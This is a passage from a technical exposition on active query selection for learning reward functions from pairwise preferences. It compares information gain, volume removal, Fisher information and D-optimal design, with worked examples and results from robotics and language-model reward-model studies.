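3. If w′ has the higher value, move to it. If it has the lower value, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current position and repeat.

In the long run, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose the person has given one answer, in favour of F at ψ = (1, −1), and the algorithm can only jump between F and C. It would always accept a jump from C to F, and would accept a jump from F to C with probability 1/e, or about 37%. It would therefore spend about 73% of its time at F, which matches the probability that Bayes' rule gives. The algorithm only uses ratios of probabilities, so the system never has to calculate the constant that makes them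 add up to one. The system can average over the samples to estimate the person's weights or predict their next answer.

The algorithm is slow because consecutive samples lie close together, so it needs many steps to cover the posterior, and it has to run again after each new answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, report that sampling only the last layer of a small neural network still took more than a thousand steps for each new answer.

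The *Laplace approximation* is a quicker alternative. It finds the peak of the posterior and centres a Gaussian there, with a covariance that matches the curvature at the peak. The one-step update saves more time by using the curvature at the old mean, with no search for the peak. For the prior N(0, I) and one answer to ψ = (2, 0), the methods give these values for the first weight:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
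|---|---|---|
| One-step update | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Exact posterior | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Both approximations move the mean too little and understate the uncertainty. The Laplace approximation is more accurate on both, but its mean is still too low because the true posterior is skewed, with its peak below its mean.

A system can also apply the Laplace approximation recursively, using each posterior as the prior for the next answer. *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification* (2015) points out that this removes the need to store or refit old data. However, the system cannot later correct an early approximation. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021) uses a similar recursive scheme to keep clinical risk models up to date, and mentions an exact sampling method that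 would take significantly more computing time.

Zhou and Biyik extended recursive Gaussian updating to neural-network rewards. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a signal-processing algorithm that updates a Gaussian belief after each noisy measurement. The method models the answer as the logistic probability plus Gaussian noise, and approximates that probability by a straight line near the current mean. For a linear reward and fixed weights, setting the noise variance to p(1 − p) gives exactly the one-step update above. A covariance matrix over all the network's parameters would be too large, so they restricted the belief to 200 directions in parameter space.

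Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. It predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four alternatives, including the Laplace approximation, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. The simulated answers came from the same logistic model that the method assumes, so these results show how well the method approximates the belief when the noise model is right. With labels from crowdsourced human annotators, none of the methods predicted answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, which a single-peaked Gaussian cannot represent.

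### The clipped likelihood

Several robotics papers use a different shortcut, which changes the likelihood itself. When sampling, they replace σ(ym) with

min(1, exp(ym)).

Bıyık and Sadigh say that they do this to speed up the sampling. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use the same form and refer readers to Sadigh and colleagues for the details. Biyik and colleagues describe it as a log-concave function whose peak value is always one. The logistic likelihood is log-concave too, so that property alone is no reason to switch. The two functions compare as follows:

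| ym | Logistic | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1 |

The clipped value is always 1 + e^(−|m|) times the logistic one, so it is twice as large at a margin of zero and almost equal at large margins. The clipped values for the two possible answers add up to more than one, so the clipped form is not a true probability model. For two hypotheses with equal and opposite margins, such as F and C at ψ = (1, −1), the factor cancels and the update is the same as with the logistic form.

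The two forms differ in how they treat weights on the same side of the boundary. Under the clipped form, an answer that agrees with two such weights leaves their relative odds unchanged, however much their margins differ. After ten identical answers to one query, the logistic model favors a margin of 1 over a margin of 0.01 by a factor of more than 40, while the clipped form favors neither. When an answer disagrees with w, the gradient of the clipped log-likelihood always has the full length of ψ, however surprising the answer is. A system that uses the clipped form therefore learns about the size of a margin only from answers that disagree with the weights.

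This matters less if the system only needs the direction of w. Bıyık and Sadigh scored their simulations by the angle between the true weights and the average of the belief, which ignores length. Even so, they set aside the error from the clipped form when proving that the method converges. Palan and colleagues include a rationality coefficient β in their logistic model but omit it from the clipped version, so their clipped formula is correct only for β = 1. For any other value, the matching form is min(1, exp(βym)).

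## Expected information gain and the rules it replaced

A system has to choose a query before it knows the answer, so it needs a forecast of how far each candidate would change the belief. The *expected information gain* is the entropy of the belief now, minus its average entropy after the answer:

I = H(w) − Σ P(a) H(w | a), with the sum running over the possible answers a.

H(w | a) is the entropy of the belief after answer a. The system computes P(a), the predicted probability of that answer, by averaging P(a | w) over its current belief. I is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights.

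If the robot gives even odds to F and C and asks the query ψ = (1, −1), either answer moves its belief to 73% on one hypothesis and 27% on the other. This lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84 bits, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits.

A single answer can increase the system's uncertainty. Suppose the probability of F is 90%, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the user picks the slower trajectory, the probability of F falls to 77% and the entropy rises to 0.78 bits. If the user picks the faster one, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The predicted probabilities are 32% for the slower choice and 68% for the faster one, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.41 bits and the expected gain is 0.06 bits. A query's expected gain is never negative.

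### The system's uncertainty and the person's

Comparing the entropies of many possible posteriors is awkward when the weights can take any value, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. It implies that

p(w | a) / p(w) = P(a | w) / P(a).

The expected information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand one. Writing that out gives

I = H(a) − average over w of H(a | w).

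The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would be to someone who already knew w. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues read the formula as a trade-off between the two. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily, so the formula needs no separate term for easiness.

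With two options, both terms use the entropy of a yes-or-no event,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If p = σ(βw·ψ) is the chance of the first option for a given w, and p̄ is the average of p over the belief, the gain is h(p̄) minus the average of h(p). At even odds between F and C, with β = 1, the four queries score as follows:

| Feature difference ψ | System's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
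|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| (3, −3) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The query with very different trajectories should provide about 400 times as much information as the one with nearly identical trajectories. The system's predictions are equally uncertain for both queries, but when the trajectories are nearly identical, almost all of that uncertainty comes from the user's near-random choice. For ψ = (1, 1), the user finds the question easy, but the system predicts the same answer under both hypotheses.

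### Estimating the gain from samples

The second form of the formula suits a belief made of samples. For each candidate query, the system takes M weight vectors from the belief, works out each one's probability of choosing the first option, and calculates

I ≈ h(average of the M probabilities) − average of the M values of h.

Suppose four sampled weight vectors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, and h(0.6) = 0.97. The separate entropies are 0.47, 0.72, 0.97 and 0.88, which average 0.76. The estimated gain is therefore 0.21 bits, and the system can calculate it without computing a posterior for either possible answer.

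### The one-bit ceiling

A query with two options can have an expected gain of at most 1 bit, because h(p̄) is at most 1 and the person's uncertainty is never below 0. The gain reaches 1 bit only if the system considers both answers equally likely and every plausible w makes the answer certain. Under the logistic model the answer is never completely certain, but large margins make it nearly certain. For example, ψ = (6, −6) would give 0.975 bits.

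Each answer gives at most one bit, which limits how fast any method can learn. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely weight vectors takes about 10 bits, so a system needs at least 10 answers on average, even if the person never errs. At 0.16 bits per answer, it would need more than 60.

### Rules that look only at the predicted answer

A simpler rule, *predictive-entropy* selection, keeps only the first of the formula's two terms, so it picks the query whose predicted answer is nearest to 50:50. For a person who never errs, this is the same as maximising the information gain, because the second term is zero. For a person whose answers are noisy, the rule cannot distinguish a question that divides the hypotheses from one that the person would answer at random. It gives the robot's first three queries the same score, 1 bit.

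*Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced for learning rewards in 2017, picks the query whose answer is expected to remove the most total weight from the belief. Multiplying the belief by the likelihood of the answer removes this weight, before Bayes' rule rescales the result.

If the total is 1 before the answer, then P(a) remains after answer a and 1 − P(a) has gone. Averaging over the answers gives

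expected weight removed = Σ P(a)(1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)²,

which is 2p̄(1 − p̄) for two options. Like h(p̄), this depends only on the predicted answer and peaks at p̄ = 0.5. With two options, the two rules therefore always rank queries in the same order. Volume removal gives 0.5 to each of the robot's first three queries and 0.09 to ψ = (1, 1).

Sadigh and colleagues used the rule to construct queries from scratch, searching over continuous trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics instead of picking from a ready-made list. They proved a bound on the number of iterations the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it converged faster than non-active methods and methods that did not construct their own queries. They then tested it with real users.

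### Identical options

Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a query whose options are the same. The argument takes three steps for a query with K options:

1. The predicted probabilities P(a) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when every answer is equally likely.
2. The expected weight removed, 1 − Σ P(a)², is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
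3. When all K options are identical, every w gives each one a probability of 1/K, so the query reaches this maximum.

When a query compares two identical trajectories, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief at every w by one half, and rescaling then restores the original belief. Ten such queries would remove 99.9% of the original weight and leave the belief unchanged. The information gain of such a query is zero, the lowest possible value.

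The claim needs care because the researchers give two versions of the objective. In the version they optimise with samples, the system averages the probabilities over w and then squares them, as above. Identical options then tie with every query whose predicted answer is 50:50. In their printed proof, they square the probabilities for each w before averaging. Identical options would then score higher than every informative query, which contradicts the researchers' own example of an easy question that ties with a useless one.

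Even in the sampled version, the tie lasts only while the belief is evenly balanced. Suppose the user has picked the faster trajectory once for ψ = (1, −1), so that the probability of F is 73%. The scores for the next query are then:

| Feature difference ψ | Predicted chance of the first option | Expected weight removed | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
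| (1, −1) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| (3, −3) | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0 |

Volume removal now ranks the first three queries in reverse order of how informative they are, because the system has begun to predict the user's answer when the trajectories differ clearly but still can't when they are nearly identical. Sampling error has a similar effect. If a sample of 100 weight vectors happens to contain 53 of F and 47 of C, the predicted chance is 0.527 for ψ = (3, −3) but 0.501 for ψ = (0.1, −0.1), so volume removal chooses the second query.

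Volume removal doesn't always fail this badly, because with many more hypotheses a system can usually find an informative query that splits the belief evenly. Bıyık and colleagues argue that it worked in earlier studies because the optimisation is imperfect. The objective has many local peaks, and a search that stops at one of them may return a more informative query than the best-scoring one. To show how the rule can go wrong, they describe a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Dividing that range in half leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, a difference few people could see.

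### Tests with simulated and real users

To compare the two rules, Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks: an abstract linear system, a car on a road, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot that reaches for a goal past an obstacle. They drew 100 true weight vectors at random and generated 500,000 candidate queries from random actions. Simulated users answered according to the logistic model. The researchers measured learning by the average cosine of the angle between the true and sampled weights, which is 1 when they point the same way.

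Choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks. The result held when users could answer "about equal", a third answer that stops identical options from being the best query under volume removal. It also held on the three tasks where the researchers searched the continuous space of trajectories instead of the list of 500,000.

Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to queries selected by information gain than to those selected by volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than to random queries. Much of the difference between the two rules therefore arises because volume removal favors hard questions, and less because information gain selects unusually easy ones.

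The same researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 queries, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. The results were:

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
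| Ease of choosing, on a seven-point scale | information gain easier (p < 0.005) | information gain easier (p < 0.005) | information gain easier (p < 0.005) |
| Queries whose options looked the same | fewer with information gain (p < 0.05) | fewer with information gain (p < 0.005) | no significant difference reported |
| Final behaviour, on a seven-point scale | information gain preferred (p < 0.05) | information gain preferred (p < 0.05) | not tested |

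For the last measure, participants compared a trajectory optimised for the reward learned through information gain with one optimised for the reward learned through volume removal. The researchers left out the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

The user studies are more important evidence than the simulations, because the simulated users followed the same model that the system assumed. People in the studies found the questions easier and liked the resulting behaviour better. But the studies included no random queries, so they cannot separate the benefit of choosing good questions from the benefit of avoiding the nearly identical pairs that volume removal tends to select.

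Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, report the same comparison in a longer journal article and add a study in which volume removal did fairly well. Fifteen people trained a Fetch robot once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 queries chosen by volume removal. They preferred the robot that had learned from queries (p < 0.05), but they did not rate that method as easier to use. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each query, and one found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

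The article also recommends collecting demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but a system that has already seen one can choose better questions. This argument is sound for a single query, but for a series, the proof assumes that picking the best query at each step collects at least as much information in total as any other series, which is not always true. In simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

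Easy questions may have a drawback too. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which questions chosen by information gain could mislead people into thinking that the robot had not learned something it had.

### What greedy selection guarantees

Both rules are *greedy*, which means they select the best next query without accounting for the ones after it. A greedy choice can be poor in the long run, so researchers looked for a guaranteed limit on the loss.

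The usual guarantee relies on *submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns. A measure of information is submodular if a query never adds more to a set of queries than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Expected information gain has this property when the answers are independent given w. For example, at even odds between F and C, asking ψ = (1, −1) should yield 0.16 bits the first time and 0.13 bits the second.

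In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues used this property to claim that greedy selection collects at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence of queries if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many. Guaranteeing 95% of that information would take about three times as many queries. They assumed a finite list of candidate queries and ignored sampling errors.

The theorem applies to a set of queries fixed in advance, but an active learner chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Active learning therefore needs *adaptive submodularity*, a stronger property than these conditions. It means that no answer can raise the expected gain from another query.

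Expected information gain lacks this property, as the robot example shows. When the probability of F is 90%, the query ψ = (1, −1) has an expected gain of 0.06 bits. If the user gives the surprising answer and picks the slower trajectory, the probability of F falls to 77%, and the expected gain of the same query rises to 0.12 bits. In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues therefore wrote that information gain comes with no theoretical guarantee.

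Volume removal has a guarantee for greedy selection, but it concerns the amount of weight removed before rescaling. As the journal article points out, this ensures little about learning. Repeatedly showing two identical trajectories satisfies the guarantee perfectly. The case for choosing by information gain therefore rests on what the quantity means and on experiments, not on a theorem about greedy selection.

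### When to stop asking

As the belief narrows, even the best query yields less information. In the robot example, asking ψ = (3, −3) for the first time has an expected gain of 0.72 bits. If the user picks the faster trajectory, asking again has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. If the user picks the faster trajectory again, asking a third time has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. They give each query Q a cost c(Q), which might stand for the time it takes to answer, and choose the query that maximises

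I(Q) − c(Q).

The system stops when even the best query has a negative value. With a cost of 0.05 bits per question, the robot would ask ψ = (3, −3) twice and stop if the user picked the faster trajectory both times. If the second answer contradicted the first, the belief would return to even odds, and the robot would continue. Expressing the cost in bits requires the designer to decide how much of a person's time a bit is worth.

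The researchers state that this rule is optimal, but the proof has the same gap as the greedy guarantee. It assumes that later queries can't be worth more than the best query available now. Suppose the probability of F is 90%, the only available query is ψ = (1, −1), and each question costs 0.065 bits. The expected gain is 0.059 bits, so the rule stops.

A system could ask once and ask again only if the user picks the slower trajectory, which happens with probability 0.315. The second question then has an expected gain of 0.115 bits. The total expected gain is 0.059 + 0.315 × 0.115 ≈ 0.095 bits, slightly more than the expected cost of 1.315 × 0.065 ≈ 0.085 bits, so continuing was worthwhile.

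This error makes the system stop too early, but it may be small in practice. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a smaller penalty to queries in which one feature differed much more than the others, because people may find those easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to set the penalties so that they would exceed the information gained from further questions once learning had levelled off, then tested the stopping rule on 100 others. On all four tasks, it stopped near the point where total information minus total penalty was highest. Results were similar when every question had the same penalty.

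### More options and answering time

The formula for expected information gain works for any number of options, with softmax probabilities in place of the logistic ones. An answer that picks one of K options can carry at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for four options and 3 bits for eight. A full ranking has K! possible answers, so a ranking of four options can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

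These are upper limits, and adding an option can lower the actual gain. Suppose the robot shows the trajectories with features (4, 1) and (1, 4), whose difference is (3, −3), and adds a compromise with features (2.5, 2.5). The compromise has a reward of 7.5 under both F and C, so choosing it doesn't help the robot tell them apart. Under the softmax model, both kinds of users choose it 17.5% of the time, and the expected gain falls from 0.72 bits to 0.60. The compromise would be more useful if the robot also had to identify users who value the two features equally.

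Larger queries also take longer to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore propose maximising expected information per second instead of per query. They were teaching a system to classify words as positive or negative. Like a linear reward, their classifier is an unknown vector that the system multiplies by each word's features, and they use the softmax to model how people select a word.

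They compared three kinds of question. A person could label one word as positive or negative, select the most positive (or most negative) of several words and label it, or rank several words and mark where the positive ones end. They timed people on the last two, with usable data from 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. Selecting from n words took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds, and ranking n words took about −0.32 + 4.41n seconds.

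The researchers then ran the learning process with simulated annotators, whose answers they generated from existing human ratings. Multiplying the number of questions by the time for each gives the following:

| Question, with the system choosing the words | Time per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | about 95 minutes |
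| Select and label one of four | 6.5 s | 468 | about 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 191 | about 55 minutes |

Ranking needs less than half as many questions as selection but takes slightly longer overall. This is a little surprising, since Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimate that ranking yields more information per second than selection at any given set size. Information gained about the classifier evidently does not perfectly predict its accuracy.

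They estimate that the best selection question has three words, because beyond that the extra information doesn't make up for the extra reading. For ranking, the rate of information gain kept rising up to ten words, the largest set they considered. With a different assumption about answering times, the best question was a selection from two words. Their conclusions may not carry over to robotics, where watching ten trajectories takes far longer than reading ten words.

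### Choosing comparisons for a ranking

Information gain about w treats every part of the weights as worth knowing, but sometimes only some of that information is needed. For example, markers in schools may compare pairs of essays so that a computer can rank the whole set. Here w is the list of the essays' unknown scores, and ψ has a 1 for the first essay in the pair, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Two essays with nearly the same score may be very hard to separate, and their order may matter little.

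*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proposes three rules that measure progress on the ranking itself. All three adapt the *knowledge gradient*, a method that values an observation by how much it should improve the final result. The first rule picks the comparison that should change the current ranking most. The second picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about each essay's rank, and the third aims to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty.

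All three rules require the system to imagine both answers to every possible pair. With 20 essays there are 190 pairs, so an exact calculation would mean fitting 380 posteriors before each question. The researchers use approximate Gaussian updates instead. They also need the predicted chance of each answer, which has no exact formula when the belief is Gaussian. If the margin has mean μ and variance v, and β = 1, they use

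p̄ ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

Uncertainty about the weights moves the predicted chance towards one half. For example, a margin with mean 2 and variance 4 gives a predicted chance of about 0.78, compared with 0.88 if the margin were known to be 2.

In experiments with synthetic data, none of the new rules was best at every noise level. At low to moderate noise, the most accurate rankings came from an older rule that picks the pair with the highest entropy, similar to predictive-entropy selection. This rule may do better here than it did in robotics because every ψ has the same length, so it cannot keep choosing smaller and smaller differences in features. At the highest noise levels, the rule that spreads the scores apart produced better rankings. The best rule therefore depends on how noisy the answers are, which the system usually doesn't know in advance.

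## How the length and direction of the feature difference matter

In a ranking of essays, every feature difference ψ has the same length, so the system can only choose which pair to ask about. A robot that generates its own trajectories can also choose how much the two options differ, and in which features. Both choices affect how much it can expect to learn from the answer.

### Expected margin and variance

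Suppose the belief about the reward weights w is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix S. The margin w·ψ is then Gaussian too, with

mean b = μ·ψ and variance v = ψᵀSψ.

Under the logistic model, the answer depends on w only through the margin. The expected information gain is therefore determined by b, the system's best estimate of the margin, and v, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate, even if ψ has thousands of entries.

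Take a robot whose best guess is μ = (2, 1), so it thinks the user values a unit of speed twice as much as a unit of clearance. Each weight has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With β = 1, five possible queries compare as follows:

| Feature difference ψ | Expected margin b | Variance v | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 5 | 0.37 |
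| (2, −4) | 0 | 20 | 0.62 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 20 | 0.09 |

The query (1, −2) offers one more unit of speed for two units less clearance. A user with weights of exactly (2, 1) would find this an even trade, so the robot can't predict the answer. But the robot is unsure of the weights, and most of the weight vectors it considers plausible give the user a clear preference one way or the other. The query (0.1, −0.2) offers the same trade at a tenth of the size, so the user can barely tell the options apart.

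The query (2, 1) is as long as (1, −2) but points along μ. Its first trajectory is faster and has more clearance, so the robot is already 96% sure the user will pick it. Making this query longer doesn't help, because the expected margin grows along with the uncertainty. Doubling the length of (1, −2), by contrast, raises the gain from 0.37 to 0.62 bits.

A good query is therefore long and has an expected margin near zero. But if the belief is much narrower in some directions than in others, the best query may have an expected margin far from zero. Suppose the robot already knows the clearance weight with a variance of 0.04 instead of 1. The even trade (1, −2) depends mostly on clearance, so the variance of its margin falls to 1.16 and its gain to 0.15 bits. The query (2, −1) has an expected margin of 3, but it depends mostly on the uncertain speed weight, and its gain is 0.18 bits.

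### The two factors in Fisher information

Calculating the expected gain means averaging over the belief for every candidate query. Fisher information is a measure that takes less computation because it uses only one value of w.

Let z be 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 if they pick the second, and let p = σ(w·ψ). The gradient of the log-likelihood is then (z − p)ψ. If w is the person's true weight vector, z equals p on average, so the average gradient is zero. The Fisher information is the covariance of this gradient. Since z is the only random part and has variance p(1 − p), the covariance is

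p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

This matrix equals the curvature of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. After many answers, the inverse of the sum of these matrices approximates the covariance of the error in the estimated weights.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a predictable query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about either player's skill. The factor ψψᵀ depends on the direction of ψ and grows with the square of its length.

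As ψ gets longer, ψψᵀ grows but p(1 − p) often shrinks. For a user with w = (2, 1), replacing ψ = (1, −1) with (3, −3) multiplies ψψᵀ by nine. It also raises p from 0.73 to 0.95, which cuts p(1 − p) to less than a quarter of its value, so the information only about doubles. At (6, −6), the user almost never errs, and the information is less than half of what (1, −1) provides.

### The best length in a fixed direction

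Suppose the system knows the direction of w but not its length, so it knows how the user balances speed against clearance but not how strongly they feel about either. The Fisher information about the length of w is then proportional to

m²p(1 − p), where p = σ(m).

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

2/m = 2p − 1, or m·tanh(m/2) = 2.

The solution is m ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.92. The most informative query is therefore one that the person answers against their preference about 8% of the time, and not one with 50:50 odds:

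| Margin m | Chance of choosing the preferred option | m²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no preferred option | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.09 |

When the person is equally likely to choose either option, the margin is zero. It would still be zero if they cared twice as much, so we can't learn how much they care from the answer. Any margin from 1.5 to 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information about this, so the exact value isn't critical.

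For any fixed direction of ψ that is not at right angles to w, the information again peaks where the margin is 2.4, because lengthening ψ multiplies the margin by the same factor. For w = (2, 1), the best query in the direction (1, −1) is (2.4, −2.4). The direction (1, −2) is at right angles to w, so the margin stays at zero and p stays at one half however long ψ becomes, and the information keeps growing with the square of the length.

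Fisher information measures how well an answer separates w from nearby weights. The earlier example instead compared two hypotheses that predict opposite answers, F with w = (2, 1) and C with w = (1, 2), which is why (6, −6) had a higher expected gain than (3, −3). If the weights were (2.1, 0.9) instead of (2, 1), the chance of choosing the first option would rise from 0.917 to 0.947 for ψ = (2.4, −2.4), but only from 0.9975 to 0.9993 for ψ = (6, −6). Very long queries are therefore good for deciding between F and C, but bad for measuring the weights precisely once F seems right.

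### D-optimal design

A system that collects several answers needs to know how much they will tell it together. *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, chooses the queries that maximise the determinant of the summed Fisher information,

det(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ψᵢψᵢᵀ), with the sum running over the queries.

With two features, the region of plausible weights after many answers is roughly an ellipse whose area is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant. Maximising the determinant therefore minimises the ellipse's area.

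Suppose the system can ask two queries of length 2, both with p = ½. Asking (2, 0) twice gives a determinant of 0, because neither answer gives any information about the second weight. Asking (2, 0) and then (1.41, 1.41), which is 45 degrees away, gives 0.5. Asking (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, gives 1. The determinant is therefore larger for a more varied set of queries, and a system that scores each query separately and takes the top few can miss that variety.

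The Bayesian version adds the prior's precision, S⁻¹, to the sum. It is closely related to information gain, because the entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. Under the one-step Gaussian update, a query adds p(1 − p)ψψᵀ to the precision, so the entropy falls by

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)ψᵀSψ) = ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v).

The query that most increases the determinant is therefore also the query with the largest information gain, provided the Gaussian approximation is accurate.

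Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) simplify this further in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* by treating the logistic model as a linear regression. Their score contains no p(1 − p), so it depends only on the features, and a system can pick a whole batch before anyone answers. Omitting p(1 − p) matters little at the start, when the prior mean is zero and every query has p = ½, but later the score doesn't fall when an answer becomes predictable. Building the batch by adding the best comparison one at a time achieves at least 63% of the highest possible score for a batch of that size.

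Guo and colleagues made the calculation fast enough to choose from more than 100 million pairs with 400 features in under an hour, where a simple implementation would have taken over ten days. They also report that choosing by mutual information worked best in earlier experiments but was intractable, and that D-optimal design was a close second.

The full version, with p(1 − p), is circular because the best queries depend on w, which the queries are meant to estimate. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, study this problem for ranking, where every ψ has the same length and only p(1 − p) varies between pairs. They derive conditions on the items' true scores under which comparing only neighbours in the ranking is best.

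For three items with equal gaps between their scores, the condition holds when the gap exceeds about 1.06. The best plan then never compares the top item with the bottom one, though it does for smaller gaps. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment first, which may be enough to identify the best plan. An active learner can instead recalculate p after each round of answers.

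### Where the local approximation fails

The formula ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v) relies on the curvature of the log-likelihood at a single point, the mean of the belief. With an expected margin of zero, p = ½ and the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + v/4). This reaches 1 bit at v = 12 and keeps growing, although an answer with two possible values can never carry more than one bit:

| Variance of the margin v | Local approximation (bits) | Exact gain (bits) |
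|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.81 |

The curvature is almost zero beyond a margin of about 5. When v = 12, the margin has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so much of the belief lies where the curvature is far smaller than the value used in the formula.

When the expected margin is large, the formula underestimates the gain instead. For ψ = (4, 2) in the robot's first belief, the expected margin is 10 and the formula gives 0.0007 bits, but the exact gain is 0.09 bits. The formula treats the answer as certain, while the robot's belief still allows a small chance that the user dislikes speed or clearance.

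These errors can change which query the system picks. In the example where the robot already knows the clearance weight well, the formula gives 0.18 bits for the even trade (1, −2) and 0.12 bits for (2, −1). The exact gains are 0.15 and 0.18 bits, so the second query is better.

The approximation is least reliable at the beginning, when the system has the most to learn. It improves as answers accumulate, because the belief narrows and v falls for every available query. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for reward models built on deep networks.

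### Tests on reward models for language models

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing comparisons for a language-model reward model. Several of them use only part of the Fisher information:

| Selection rule | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Entropy | predicted answers near 50:50 |
| Maximum difference | large predicted differences in reward |
| Design matrix | long and varied ψ, whatever the predicted answer |
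| D-optimal | long and varied ψ with p near ½ |
| Past-aware D-optimal | the same, taking earlier queries into account |

They also tested a *coreset* rule, which selects a small set of comparisons meant to train nearly the same model as the full set, and BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch.

The responses came from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, answering prompts from two Anthropic datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was a small neural network on top of frozen embeddings, and φ was the output of its last hidden layer. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts, built a pool of 20,000 candidate comparisons, had 125 to 1,000 of them labelled, and retrained the network.

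They then measured how well the model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The two D-optimal rules performed best and were the most stable across five repetitions. They also improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend.

BatchBALD targets information gain directly, so its weaker results are surprising. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the D-optimal rules treat the network's earlier layers as fixed and include uncertainty only in the last layer, which makes them less sensitive to the choice of prior. In practice, an approximate score with a stable estimate of uncertainty may work better than a more exact score with a poor estimate.

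Shen and colleagues also tried *cross-prompt* comparisons, in which the two responses answer different prompts. This usually improved learning for every selection rule, and the entropy rule gained the most. A likely reason is that two replies to the same prompt have much in common, so ψ is short. The entropy rule does not select for length, so it benefits when the pool contains more long differences. Cross-prompt comparisons can also show whether a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to another, which comparisons within a prompt cannot.

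However, the labels came from existing reward models, not people. A reward model can score any two replies on one scale, but a person may have no clear opinion on whether a good recipe is better than a good history lesson. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people judge all prompts by a single reward function. Their results show that cross-prompt queries would help if people could answer them as consistently as a reward model does.

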